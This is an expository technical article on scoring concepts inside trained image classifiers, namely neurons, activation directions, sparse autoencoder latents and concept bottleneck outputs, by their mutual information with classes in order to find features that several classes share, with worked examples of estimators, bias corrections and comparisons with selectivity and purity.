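# Using mutual information between concepts and classes to find shared features in a trained vision network

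## Concepts, classes and mutual information

An image classifier assigns an image to one category from a fixed list, such as "church", "zebra" or "petrol pump". Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn this task from labelled photographs. A trained network computes many internal features between the pixels and the answer, and some of these respond to images from more than one category. For example, *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) describes a feature that often responds to images of churches and also to petrol pumps with a tower-like shape.

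Analysts can search systematically for shared features like this one by using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They compute it between each internal feature and each category, and the resulting table shows which categories share a feature, including categories that seem unrelated. The method draws on information theory and on research into the internals of neural networks and statistical dependence.

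### From pixels to a predicted class

A network is a sequence of functions called layers. Each layer combines its input numbers using weights learned in training, then passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. VGG-16, an older network common in this literature, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, so each filter produces a map of activations, one for every position. A fully connected layer mixes all its inputs together, so its activations no longer correspond to positions in the image.

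The last layer produces one number per category, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The category with the highest probability is the predicted class.

The class label is the correct category according to the dataset, and it can often differ from the class the network predicts. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 0.27% for random guessing, but its predicted class still differed from the class label on almost half the images.

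### Four kinds of concept

A concept here is any feature inside the network that gives one number per image. That number, the concept activation, measures how strongly the concept responds to the image. An analyst can compute the mutual information between a concept and a class without naming the concept, but the concept usually needs a name before anyone can make sense of the result.

The simplest concept is a single neuron, which in a convolutional layer means a single filter. Bau and colleagues named each neuron after the visual category that best matched the image regions where it was most active (its top 1% of activations). A separate segmentation model had marked the regions belonging to each of 1,825 categories, such as trees, heads and wood. One of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer responded to airplanes, although the training data had only scene labels, such as "runway"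 and "hangar", and none for airplanes. A cut-off of 23.4 on the neuron's peak activation in each image separated airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. The neuron's regions overlapped with the marked airplanes by only 9.0% (shared area divided by combined area), so "airplane neuron" is a convenient but fairly loose name.

Individual neurons are also an awkward unit of analysis. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, trained small classifiers to recognise named visual categories from the filters of AlexNet, another early network. For most kinds of category, accuracy kept improving until the classifier had about 50 filters, and many filters helped encode several categories. This is a reason to look at combinations of neurons.

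A direction in activation space assigns a weight to each neuron in a layer. The standard method for finding one comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The analyst collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and random images for contrast, then records the layer's activations for both sets. A linear classifier learns to separate the two. The direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. To get the concept activation for a new image, the analyst multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight and adds up the results. Some of the experiments by Kim and colleagues needed only about 30 example images.

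Because the analyst chose the examples, the concept's name is already known, but its direction is less certain. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that the direction depends on which random images the analyst draws and on chance in the classifier's training, and *α-TCAV* (2026) treats it as a random vector. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that directions can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with other concepts, or dependent on where the concept appears in the image. A mutual information score for "stripes" is therefore a score for only one stripes direction, so it would be sensible to train several and see how much the scores vary.

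Sparse autoencoders find concepts without examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that an analyst trains on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation vector x as a much longer list z, whose entries are called latents, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + d

E and D are tables of learned weights, b and d are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of the latents:

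loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the latents)

The penalty, whose strength is λ, pushes most latents to zero on any given image. A common variant keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) explains that sparse autoencoders are used because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that do not look alike. With many more latents than neurons, each latent can in principle represent a single thing, but whether a given latent does so has to be tested.

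Researchers now apply the method to recent networks. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on 1.2 million images, with 8 to 32 times as many latents as input activations. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) uses DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP. These are general-purpose image encoders with no class list, so the researchers trained a linear classifier on the latents to supply the classes. The latents have no names at first, and people usually name them by looking at the images that activate them most.

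The remaining kind of concept requires a different network, a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into concept values and f turns those values into a class. They built one model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays using 10 clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The concept activation is the value g outputs.

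There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, f learns from the true concept annotations. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, including the mistakes. Joint training fits both together, with a weight that sets how much concept errors count relative to class errors. The jointly trained bird model misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, while the other two were wrong about 24% of the time. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network. They also predicted the concepts much more accurately. Their error rate on the bird attributes was about 3%, against 9.3% for a linear classifier reading the attributes out of an ordinary network.

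A unit in the bottleneck might not represent the concept it is named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the concepts back to the image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. Later designs also let the class depend on more than the concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes how to convert one layer of an already trained network into a bottleneck, and a side channel that lets the final classifier use information the concepts cannot express.

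Other bottleneck models learn their own concepts instead of using named ones. The network in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) learns its concepts and the classes together, and each concept activation lies between 0 and 1. On handwritten digits, 0 and 9 shared three of the most frequently active concepts, and a concept for the lower end of the 9's vertical stroke distinguished them.

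### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If Y is the class label and p(y) is the share of images with label y, the entropy of Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over all the classes. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and 365 equally common classes have about 8.5 bits.

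Now let C be a concept activation. The conditional entropy H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, once C is known. Mutual information is the difference:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

An equivalent formula, and the one that Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, give in its version for binned data, is

I(C; Y) = Σ p(c, y) log₂ ( p(c, y) / (p(c) p(y)) )

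Here p(c, y) is the share of images with both concept value c and label y. If the concept and the label are independent, p(c, y) equals p(c) times p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero. If they are dependent, the mutual information is positive.

Suppose there are 100 images, 50 of zebras and 50 of horses, and a "stripes" concept that is active on 40 of the zebras and 10 of the horses. Without the concept, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Of the 50 images where the concept is active, 80% are zebras, and of the 50 where it is inactive, 20% are. Both splits have an entropy of about 0.722 bits, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.722 bits and the mutual information is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. Predicting the label from the concept would be right 80% of the time, but most of the original uncertainty, measured in bits, remains.

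Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. A concept that is either on or off therefore carries at most 1 bit, which is too little to identify which of 365 classes an image belongs to. A concept that is active on nearly every image carries very little information. For example, one of the bird concepts in Wang and colleagues covers feet, which most species show, so knowing that a photograph contains feet hardly narrows down the species.

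The way people annotate concepts also affects the score. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy bird annotations by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow got that label. After this step the species determines the annotation, so the mutual information between an annotated attribute and the species equals the attribute's entropy. The voting rule guarantees this, even if half the photographs hide the wings.

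One reason to use mutual information rather than the more familiar correlation is that class labels have no order. Correlating an activation with "church, zebra, petrol pump" would require numbering the classes, and the result would depend on the numbering. Kinney and Atwal note that mutual information works for any mix of numbers and categories. Rescaling the activations also leaves it unchanged, which is useful when one concept's activations run from 0 to 1 and another's peak above 23.

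The other reason is that ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures straight-line relationships and can miss others. For example, suppose a latent is +1 on half of the zebras, −1 on the other half and 0 on every horse. Its average is zero for both animals, so its correlation with the label is zero. But the animal can always be identified from the latent's value, so the mutual information is one bit. Such a latent could occur in Flovik's autoencoder, where latents can be positive or negative. The method ranks latents for each class by the size of their average activation, so a latent with an inconsistent sign cancels out. Flovik wants this cancelling because it filters noise, but it would also hide a latent like the one in the example.

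Mutual information does not show the direction of an association. If stripes were active on 10 zebras and 40 horses, the score would still be 0.278 bits, even though the concept would now indicate horses. The analyst has to check the frequencies separately to see which class the concept is more common in. The score also does not show cause. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might be closely associated with arthritis without causing it. Finally, the calculation uses the true probabilities, but in practice these have to be estimated from a finite set of images.

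Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct class falls. *Neural Network Classifier as Mutual Information Evaluator* (2021) proves that, when classes are equally common, the lowest penalty a softmax classifier can reach depends only on the number of classes and the mutual information between images and labels. Training therefore rewards a network for extracting information about the class. However, the result concerns the image as a whole and does not show which concepts carry that information.

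### Label, prediction and use

Mutual information can show whether a concept predicts the class label or the network's predicted class, depending on which is used as Y. It cannot show whether the network uses the concept to choose a class, although people often read a high score as showing any of the three.

A single misclassified image makes a table of class labels differ from a table of predicted classes. Suppose the network correctly classifies 99 of the 100 zebras and horses from the earlier example, but classifies a horse in a striped blanket as a zebra. The horse activates the stripes concept, so it counts as a horse with stripes in the first table and as a zebra with stripes in the second.

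| Stripes concept | Labelled zebra | Labelled horse | Predicted zebra | Predicted horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 40 | 10 | 41 | 9 |
| Inactive | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |

The mutual information with the class label is still 0.278 bits, but with the predicted class it is now about 0.299 bits. The gap grows with the number of mistakes. If a network classified every image with active stripes as a zebra and every other image as a horse, it would be right on 80 of the 100 images. The mutual information between stripes and the predicted class would then be 1 bit, while with the label it would still be 0.278 bits. An analyst should use the labels to find what the photographs in a class have in common, and the predictions to understand the network's behaviour, including its errors.

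Even that full bit would not establish that the network uses the concept. A neuron could be active on exactly the images the network classifies as zebras, and so have the highest possible score, but have no effect on the output because its outgoing weights are all zero. In a less extreme case, the network might classify zebras by the shape of the mane, and stripes could still score highly because they tend to appear together with it. For this reason, Kim and colleagues test use separately. After finding the stripes direction, they move the activations slightly along it and check whether the zebra logit goes up.

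A concept bottleneck model comes closest to guaranteeing that the network uses a concept to predict a class, since the class depends only on the concepts, but f can still give any single concept a weight of zero. In most networks, the only way to find out whether a concept is used is to change it and watch the output. The result can differ between classes that share the concept. When Flovik suppressed the tower feature, accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches.

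## Computing the scores and finding shared concepts

The procedure takes a trained network and a set of labelled images and produces a table with a row for each concept and a column for each class. Its steps come from several lines of work. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) published a version close to the whole procedure in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, where they scored every neuron in small networks that classify handwritten digits, clothing and tiny photographs.

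### Choosing a layer and a set of images

The analyst first chooses a layer, because scores from different layers are hard to compare. In Amjad and colleagues' digit networks, neurons in the second hidden layer generally carried more information about the class than neurons in the first. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that class selectivity, a related measure, also increased with depth in two larger networks. Early neurons tend to detect general features, which provide little information about the class until later layers combine them. A ranking that mixed layers would consist mostly of concepts from the deepest one, so it is better to rank each layer separately.

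The images should not come from the data used to train the network or any sparse autoencoder. Networks can memorise their training images. For example, Morcos and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. A concept might therefore match the labels on the training images but not on new ones. To avoid this problem, Amjad and colleagues set aside 20% of the training images. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) used the validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because the test labels are not public.

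It also helps to have the same number of images from each class. Otherwise, the largest classes have the most influence on how often a concept is active overall, which affects the scores of all the other classes.

### Reducing each concept to one number per image

A convolutional layer gives a concept one activation for each position in the image, and many newer networks give one for each patch. The analyst has to combine these into a single number. Morcos and colleagues took the mean over all positions. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) divided each image into 256 patches and took the maximum.

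The mean can hide small objects. Suppose a concept for fish eyes has an activation of 10 on two patches of an image and 0 on the other 254, so its mean is about 0.08. On a second image with no eye, the concept has a faint activation of 0.1 on every patch, perhaps because of a background texture. Its mean there is 0.1, which is higher than for the image with the eye. The maximum ranks the images correctly, with 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

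The maximum has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reflect how much of the image the concept covers. One patch of scales can count as much as a shoal of fish, and a single stray activation can set the value for the image. Both methods also lose the concept's location.

If activations cannot be negative and the analyst counts anything above zero as active, the choice between the mean and the maximum makes no difference, because both are above zero whenever at least one patch is active. But with many patches, a cut-off of zero can make a concept look active in almost every image. If each of 256 patches independently had a 1% chance of a stray activation, about 92% of images would have at least one, and the analyst would need a higher cut-off.

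Some concepts already have one value per image, including the outputs of a concept bottleneck model, neurons in fully connected layers, and the latents of the sparse autoencoders that Jacquier and colleagues trained on a single vector per image.

### Deciding when a concept is active

The simplest way to estimate the probabilities is to treat the concept as either active or inactive on each image. Amjad and colleagues used a cut-off of 0 for ReLU neurons and 0.5 for sigmoid neurons, whose activations lie between 0 and 1. Jacquier and colleagues also counted a latent as active whenever it was above 0. A direction in activation space has no natural cut-off, so the analyst must choose one, such as the value that the activation exceeds on 10% of images.

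An alternative is to divide the activations into several bins, such as "zero", "weak" and "strong". Amjad and colleagues tried this and found that the rankings within each layer hardly changed. In one set of sigmoid networks, four bins showed that neurons in the second layer were more selective, but two did not. These were small networks with ten classes, so it is still worth trying several cut-offs on a larger network.

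### Counting by class

The next step is to count how often the concept is active in each class. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports such frequencies for two sparse autoencoder latents. One was active mainly on several species of gull, while the other responded to heads and throats across different classes. Both can be shared concepts, but the gull latent only connects classes that are obviously related.

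For an on-or-off concept, the formulas need just a few quantities. Let q be the share of all images on which the concept is active, and q(y) the share within class y. Let r(y) be the share among images outside class y. The entropy of something that happens with probability q is

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The multi-class score, which is the mutual information between the concept and the full class label, is

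I(C; Y) = h(q) − Σ p(y) h(q(y))

The one-versus-rest score for class y is the mutual information between the concept and the question of whether an image belongs to that class:

I(C; is it y?) = h(q) − p(y) h(q(y)) − (1 − p(y)) h(r(y))

The lift is q(y) / q. A lift of 2 means the concept is active twice as often in the class as over all images.

Suppose there are ten classes with 100 images each, including fish, musical instruments and clocks. A concept is active on 80% of the fish images, 80% of the instrument images and 5% of the images in every other class.

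| | Fish | Instruments | Each of the other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active images | 80 | 80 | 5 |
| Inactive images | 20 | 20 | 95 |
| One-versus-rest score (bits) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.015 |
| Lift | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |

The concept is active on 80 + 80 + 8 × 5 = 200 of the 1,000 images, so q is 0.2 and h(q) is 0.722 bits. Within the fish and instrument classes, the entropy is also 0.722 bits, since an 80% chance is as uncertain as a 20% chance. Within each of the other classes, it is 0.286 bits. The average over all ten classes is

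0.2 × 0.722 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.374 bits

and the multi-class score is 0.722 − 0.374 = 0.348 bits.

To compute the fish score, the analyst combines the other nine classes into one group. The concept is active on 120 of those 900 images, or 13.3%, so its entropy within the group is 0.567 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.722 + 0.9 × 0.567 = 0.582 bits, and the one-versus-rest score is 0.722 − 0.582 = 0.140 bits. Instruments have the same score.

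The concept is active on 5% of the clock images and 195 of the 900 other images, or 21.7%. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.286 + 0.9 × 0.754 = 0.707 bits, so the score is about 0.015 bits. Although the concept has nothing to do with clocks, the score is above zero because seeing the concept makes a clock less likely. Only 5 of the 200 active images are clocks, so the probability falls from 10% to 2.5%. The lift of 0.25 shows that the concept is usually absent from clocks. Without checking the lift, an analyst might conclude that all ten classes share the concept.

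Absence also contributes to the multi-class score. Amjad and colleagues describe a quantity called specific information, which measures how much the concept's behaviour in one class differs from its behaviour overall:

D(y) = q(y) log₂( q(y) / q ) + (1 − q(y)) log₂( (1 − q(y)) / (1 − q) )

This is 1.2 bits for fish and for instruments, and about 0.136 bits for each of the other classes. The average over the ten classes equals the multi-class score of 0.348 bits. Of this, 0.240 bits come from the two classes where the concept is common and 0.108 bits from the eight where it is rare, so almost a third of the score reflects the concept's absence. The one-versus-rest scores instead sum to about 0.397 bits, because the ten yes-or-no questions overlap.

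One-versus-rest scores also depend on the number of classes. With ten equally common classes, the question "is it a fish?" has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and no concept can score higher than that. With 1,000 equally common classes, the limit is only 0.011 bits, so a tiny score on ImageNet may be close to the maximum. Dividing each score by its limit makes scores easier to compare across datasets.

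### Ranking pairs of classes

To find which classes share a concept, the analyst needs a rule for scoring pairs. There is no standard one. An illustrative rule is:

1. For each concept, keep only the classes with a lift above 1.
2. For every pair of the remaining classes, take the smaller of their two one-versus-rest scores.
3. For each pair of classes, record the concept with the highest result, then sort the pairs.

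In the example, the pair of fish and instruments scores 0.140 bits. Ten classes make 45 pairs, and the other 44 each include at least one class with a lift of 0.25, so the rule removes them. Without the lift condition, each of those pairs would have scored 0.015 bits.

Taking the smaller score prevents a concept from scoring highly for a pair of classes when it is strongly associated with only one of them. For example, suppose another concept is active on 95% of fish, 15% of instruments and 1% of everything else. Its lift for instruments is about 1.27, so it passes the first step, but its one-versus-rest scores are 0.341 bits for fish and less than 0.001 bits for instruments. Averaging them would give 0.171 bits and rank this concept above the one active on 80% of both classes, whereas taking the smaller score gives it nearly zero.

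A lift just above 1 is weak evidence, so an analyst could require 2 or more. The smallest score worth taking seriously depends on how large a score can arise by chance.

The cut-off for activity can also decide whether a pair appears in the ranking. Suppose the concept from the main example is active on 80 fish images with an activation of 3, and on its other images with an activation of 1. With a cut-off of 0, the scores are the same as before. Raising the cut-off to 2 leaves the concept active only on the fish. The fish score rises to 0.330 bits and the lift for instruments falls to zero, so the concept no longer counts as shared. Both results are correct, because instruments do activate the concept, but only weakly.

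Many of the highest-scoring pairs may be unsurprising, such as two species of gull. To find less obvious pairs, the analyst can use WordNet, the database of English words from which ImageNet takes its classes. WordNet arranges nouns in a hierarchy from specific to general, and the distance between two classes is the number of links on the shortest path between them. In a simplified hierarchy, trout and salmon are both fish, so the path between them has two links. The path from trout to violin has six, since it goes up through fish and animal to object, then down through artefact and instrument. The analyst could, for example, flag a pair as unrelated if its distance is in the top 25% across all pairs.

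The flag only helps decide which pairs to look at first. The number of links depends partly on how finely WordNet divides each branch. The hierarchy also groups things by what they are, which may differ from how they look. Sharks and dolphins are far apart because one is a fish and the other a mammal, but a shared concept for dorsal fins would not be surprising. Churches and petrol pumps, by contrast, are both artefacts, so the rule might miss the shared tower feature that Flovik found.

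### Estimating the score without a cut-off

Estimating mutual information by counting requires a cut-off or bins, and the result depends on where they are. *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (Ross, 2014) describes a method that needs neither when one variable is a category and the other is a continuous number. The method is adapted from one for two continuous variables in *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004).

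The method checks whether images with similar activations tend to belong to the same class. For each image, the analyst finds the k-th nearest image of the same class, where "nearest" means having the most similar activation. The analyst then counts how many images of any class are at least as close, and calls this number m. The image's contribution is

ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(m)

where N is the number of images, N_y is the number in the image's class, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The average over all images is the estimated mutual information in nats. Dividing it by 0.693 gives bits.

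For example, suppose there are 1,000 images in ten equal classes, and k is 3. If an image's three nearest neighbors all share its class, m is 3 and the contribution is about 3.3 bits, roughly the full uncertainty about the class. If the third-nearest image of the same class is only the sixth-nearest overall, m is 6 and the contribution falls to about 2.2 bits. If activation were unrelated to class, m would usually be around 30, since only one image in ten belongs to the class, and the contributions would average close to zero.

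Ross compared the nearest-neighbour method with binning on artificial data for which he could calculate the true answer. Binning gave estimates that were too high when each bin held few points and too low when each held many. The best number of points per bin was also hard to predict. It was about 100 for one dataset and 600 for another, though both had 10,000 points and the same class frequencies. The nearest-neighbour method worked well with any small k. Kraskov and colleagues recommend a k between 2 and 4 for their version.

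However, the method assumes that two images almost never have exactly the same activation. This is reasonable for a direction in activation space, but not for a sparse autoencoder latent or a ReLU neuron, which may be exactly zero on most images. In the fish-and-instrument example, 800 of the 1,000 activations are zero. For each of those images, the third-nearest image of the same class is at distance zero, as are all 799 other inactive images, so m is 799 and the image contributes about −5 bits. The estimate for the whole dataset would be well below zero, but mutual information can't be negative.

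Kraskov and colleagues suggest separating the tied values by adding random noise to the data, on the order of 10⁻¹⁰. The noise is unrelated to the class, so it adds no information. The other solution is an estimator from *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (2017), designed for variables that are partly continuous and partly discrete. As Mesner and Shalizi (2019) explain in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, when the distance to the k-th neighbour is zero, the method replaces k with the number of tied images that have the same label. In the example, k becomes 19 for a fish image in which the concept is inactive, because there are 19 other such images. The image's contribution is then about −2.1 bits, close to the correct value of −2. It is negative because an inactive concept makes a fish less likely, but the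 average over all images is positive.

Mesner and Shalizi noticed that even when the distance to the k-th neighbour is above zero, several points can still be tied at that distance, and counting only k of them makes the estimate too low. Their version counts them all, and it was more accurate than similar methods in their simulations.

For a concept that is mostly zero, it is also possible to separate the information in whether the concept is active from the information in how strongly it is active:

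I(C; Y) = I(active or not; Y) + q × I(C; Y among active images)

This is exact, because every inactive image has the same activation, so the strength can only add information among the active ones. The analyst can get the first term by counting and the second by using the nearest-neighbour method on the active images. If the activation is 3 for active fish and 1 for all other active images, counting is enough for both terms because there are only two strengths. The strength adds 0.194 bits, for a total of 0.543 bits, but these extra bits come from telling fish apart from the other classes. A higher total can therefore mean that the concept treats the two classes less alike, which is another reason to look at the frequencies and average strengths by class.

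The last alternative is to train a classifier to predict the class from the concept activation. Qin, Kim and Gedeon (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax with Cross-Entropy*, use the connection between cross-entropy and mutual information to turn the classifier's loss into an estimate. With M equally common classes,

estimated information = log M − average cross-entropy

In the fish-and-instrument example, the best possible classifier has a cross-entropy of 2.974 bits. The uncertainty about ten equally likely classes is 3.322 bits, so the difference is again 0.348 bits. A worse classifier has a higher cross-entropy, so on average the method gives a lower bound on the mutual information, as long as the analyst measures cross-entropy on images the classifier wasn't trained on.

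Qin and colleagues tested this estimate on artificial data with five classes. When the input was a single number, they estimated 0.99 nats, compared with a reference value of 1.03. With ten numbers, they estimated 1.54 nats, compared with 1.60. When the classes had unequal sizes, the uncorrected formula could overestimate, giving 1.11 nats instead of 1.02 for a single number. Their correction, which weights each class inside the softmax by its frequency, gave 0.96.

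A classifier can handle zeros, but a linear one can miss information. It would detect no information in the earlier latent that is +1 or −1 on zebras and 0 on horses, because it cannot classify both positive and negative values as zebras while classifying zero as a horse. For a single on-or-off concept, counting gives the same answer without training a classifier. A classifier is more useful for estimating the information in many concepts at once.

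Counting is therefore a sensible default for sparse latents, and the mixed estimator can check the result when activation strength might matter. The ordinary nearest-neighbour method suits directions and other concepts whose activations rarely repeat.

### Comparison with selectivity and purity

Researchers often use simpler measures to describe the relationship between a concept and classes. Morcos and colleagues used a class selectivity index. The analyst calculates the concept's mean activation in each class, then compares the highest mean with the mean over all the other classes:

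selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

For activations that cannot be negative, the index is 0 if the concept has the same mean activation in every class, and 1 if it is active in only one class.

Jacquier and colleagues measured class purity. They first found each latent's dominant class, the one with the most active images. Binary purity is the share of active images that belong to this class:

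binary purity = active images in the dominant class / all active images

Weighted purity replaces the number of images with the sum of their activations, so strong responses count for more.

If each activation in the fish-and-instrument example counts as 1 or 0, the mean is 0.8 for fish and 0.133 across the other nine classes, so the selectivity index is 0.667 / 0.933 = 0.71. Binary purity is 80 / 200 = 0.40. The table compares this concept with two others. One is active on 80% of images in a single class, and the other on 80% of images in five classes. Both are active on 5% of images in the remaining classes.

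| Classes where the concept is common | Multi-class score (bits) | Selectivity index | Binary purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish only | 0.214 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Fish and instruments | 0.348 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Five classes | 0.480 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

As more classes share the concept, selectivity and purity fall but mutual information rises. An analyst who looked only for selective or pure concepts would discard the shared ones. Morcos and colleagues found the same contrast in real networks trained on small photographs in ten classes. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made individual filters less selective but increased their mutual information with the class.

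A concept can have low purity without being shared. Suppose a concept is active on 80 fish and on 120 other images spread evenly over the remaining nine classes. Its selectivity is still 0.71 and its purity is still 0.40, but it has no second class. Its multi-class score is 0.140 bits, compared with 0.348 when most of the other active images are instruments. The multi-class score does not identify the classes involved, so the one-versus-rest scores and lifts are still necessary.

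Purity also depends on how often a latent is active. Jacquier and colleagues used sparse autoencoders with 8,192 latents, at most k of which could be active on any image. For a supervised image classifier, average binary purity on ImageNet was 0.244 with k set to 32 and 0.065 with k set to 128. Some of this drop is unavoidable. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images in each class, and with k at 32, the average latent can be active on about 195 of the 50,000 images. A latent active on 195 images cannot have a purity above 50 / 195, or 0.26. With k at 128, the average latent can be active on about 781 images, which lowers the limit to 0.06. Latents that are active less often than average can exceed these limits.

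Weighted purity was higher than binary purity for all three image encoders that Jacquier and colleagues studied. For the supervised classifier with k at 32, weighted purity was 0.417 and binary purity was 0.244. Strong activations were therefore more likely to come from the dominant class, and many of the activations in other classes were weak. A table of shared concepts built with a cut-off of zero would include those weak activations. Adding a training penalty on latents not among the k largest raised binary purity in the same setting to 0.384, so the number of shared concepts an analyst finds may depend on how the sparse autoencoder is trained as well as on the network.

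Other measures compare only two classes. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) scores each latent by the mutual information between whether it is active and which of two equally likely datasets an input came from. Beattie and colleagues rank latents by how well their activations separate two groups, from 0 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation. They used this to find the wing markings that distinguish butterfly subspecies that mimic each other. In the example, both measures would score the concept zero for fish against instruments, because it is equally common in the two classes. For fish against clocks, the first would give 0.480 bits and the second 0.75. These methods help find what makes two classes different, but they cannot distinguish a concept both classes share from one neither has.

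## Chance, bias and the order of the ranking

Scoring a concept by counting gives the plug-in estimate of mutual information, which uses observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. With a finite number of images, this estimate is usually too high. Suppose a concept is active at random on half of all images, so it carries no information about the class. If it is active on 6 of 10 fish images and 4 of 10 clock images, it scores 0.029 bits. It would get the same score with 4 fish and 6 clocks. Because mutual information can't be negative, chance differences in either direction raise the score instead of cancelling out.

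An error of a few hundredths of a bit hardly matters for one strong concept, but it matters in a ranking of thousands of small scores, because chance raises some of them much more than others.

### The size of the bias

The plug-in estimate of entropy is too low because a small sample looks less varied than the population it came from. For a variable with m possible values and N samples, the shortfall is about (m − 1)/(2N) nats. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, traces this standard approximation to work by Miller in 1955.

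Mutual information equals the entropy of the concept plus the entropy of the class, minus the entropy of the two taken as a pair. With r activation bins and s classes, the pair has rs possible values, so its entropy has the largest shortfall. Subtracting a number that is too low makes the result too high. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, adds up the three errors:

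bias ≈ −(r − 1)/2N − (s − 1)/2N + (rs − 1)/2N = (r − 1)(s − 1)/2N nats

Dividing by ln 2, or 0.693, gives the bias in bits:

bias ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2N ln 2)

The bias can be larger than the true mutual information. Bâ gives the example of a motor insurer that sorts drivers into three age groups and claims into four levels of severity. The true mutual information is 0.0097 nats, but with 100 drivers the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times as much. The formula also shows that the bias grows with the number of bins. Dividing activations into four bins instead of two triples it.

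### Noise above a perfect detector

For an on-or-off concept on the 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, r is 2 and s is 1,000, so the bias is

1 × 999 / (2 × 50,000 × 0.693) = 0.0144 bits

A concept that is active at random on 20% of the images will therefore have a multi-class score of about 0.0144 bits. A perfect detector, active on all 50 images of one class and on no others, scores only 0.0114 bits. Its score equals its own entropy, which is low because it is active on just 0.1% of images. The random concept's score varies from sample to sample by only about 0.0006 bits, so it will almost always rank above the perfect detector.

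*Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables* (2019) covers cases where one variable has many possible values and the other only a few, and notes that independent variables can appear to be related.

Subtracting the bias with this formula doesn't change the order, because r and s are the same for every on-or-off concept and each one loses the same 0.0144 bits. The Miller-Madow correction, which Paninski describes, instead counts only the combinations of concept value and class that occur in the data. In nearly every class, the random concept is active on some images and inactive on others, so about 2,000 combinations occur and the correction subtracts the full 0.0144 bits. For the perfect detector, only 1,000 combinations occur, and the correction is close to zero.

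This puts the two concepts in the right order, but rare concepts can still score too high. Suppose another concept is active on 50 images chosen at random. They will fall in about 49 different classes, and the concept will score about 0.0044 bits. The Miller-Madow correction removes only 0.0007 bits of this. A better baseline is the average score after shuffling the labels, which keeps the number of active images the same.

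| Concept | Plug-in score | Minus the same bias for all | Miller-Madow | Minus the shuffled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector of one class | 0.0114 | −0.0030 | 0.0114 | 0.0070 |
| Active at random on 20% of images | 0.0144 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active at random on 50 images | 0.0044 | −0.0100 | 0.0037 | 0 |

Most sparse autoencoder latents are rare in this sense. In Jacquier and colleagues' sparser setting, latents can be active on at most 195 images on average. A latent active on 195 random images would score about 0.010 bits, while the formula gives 0.0144.

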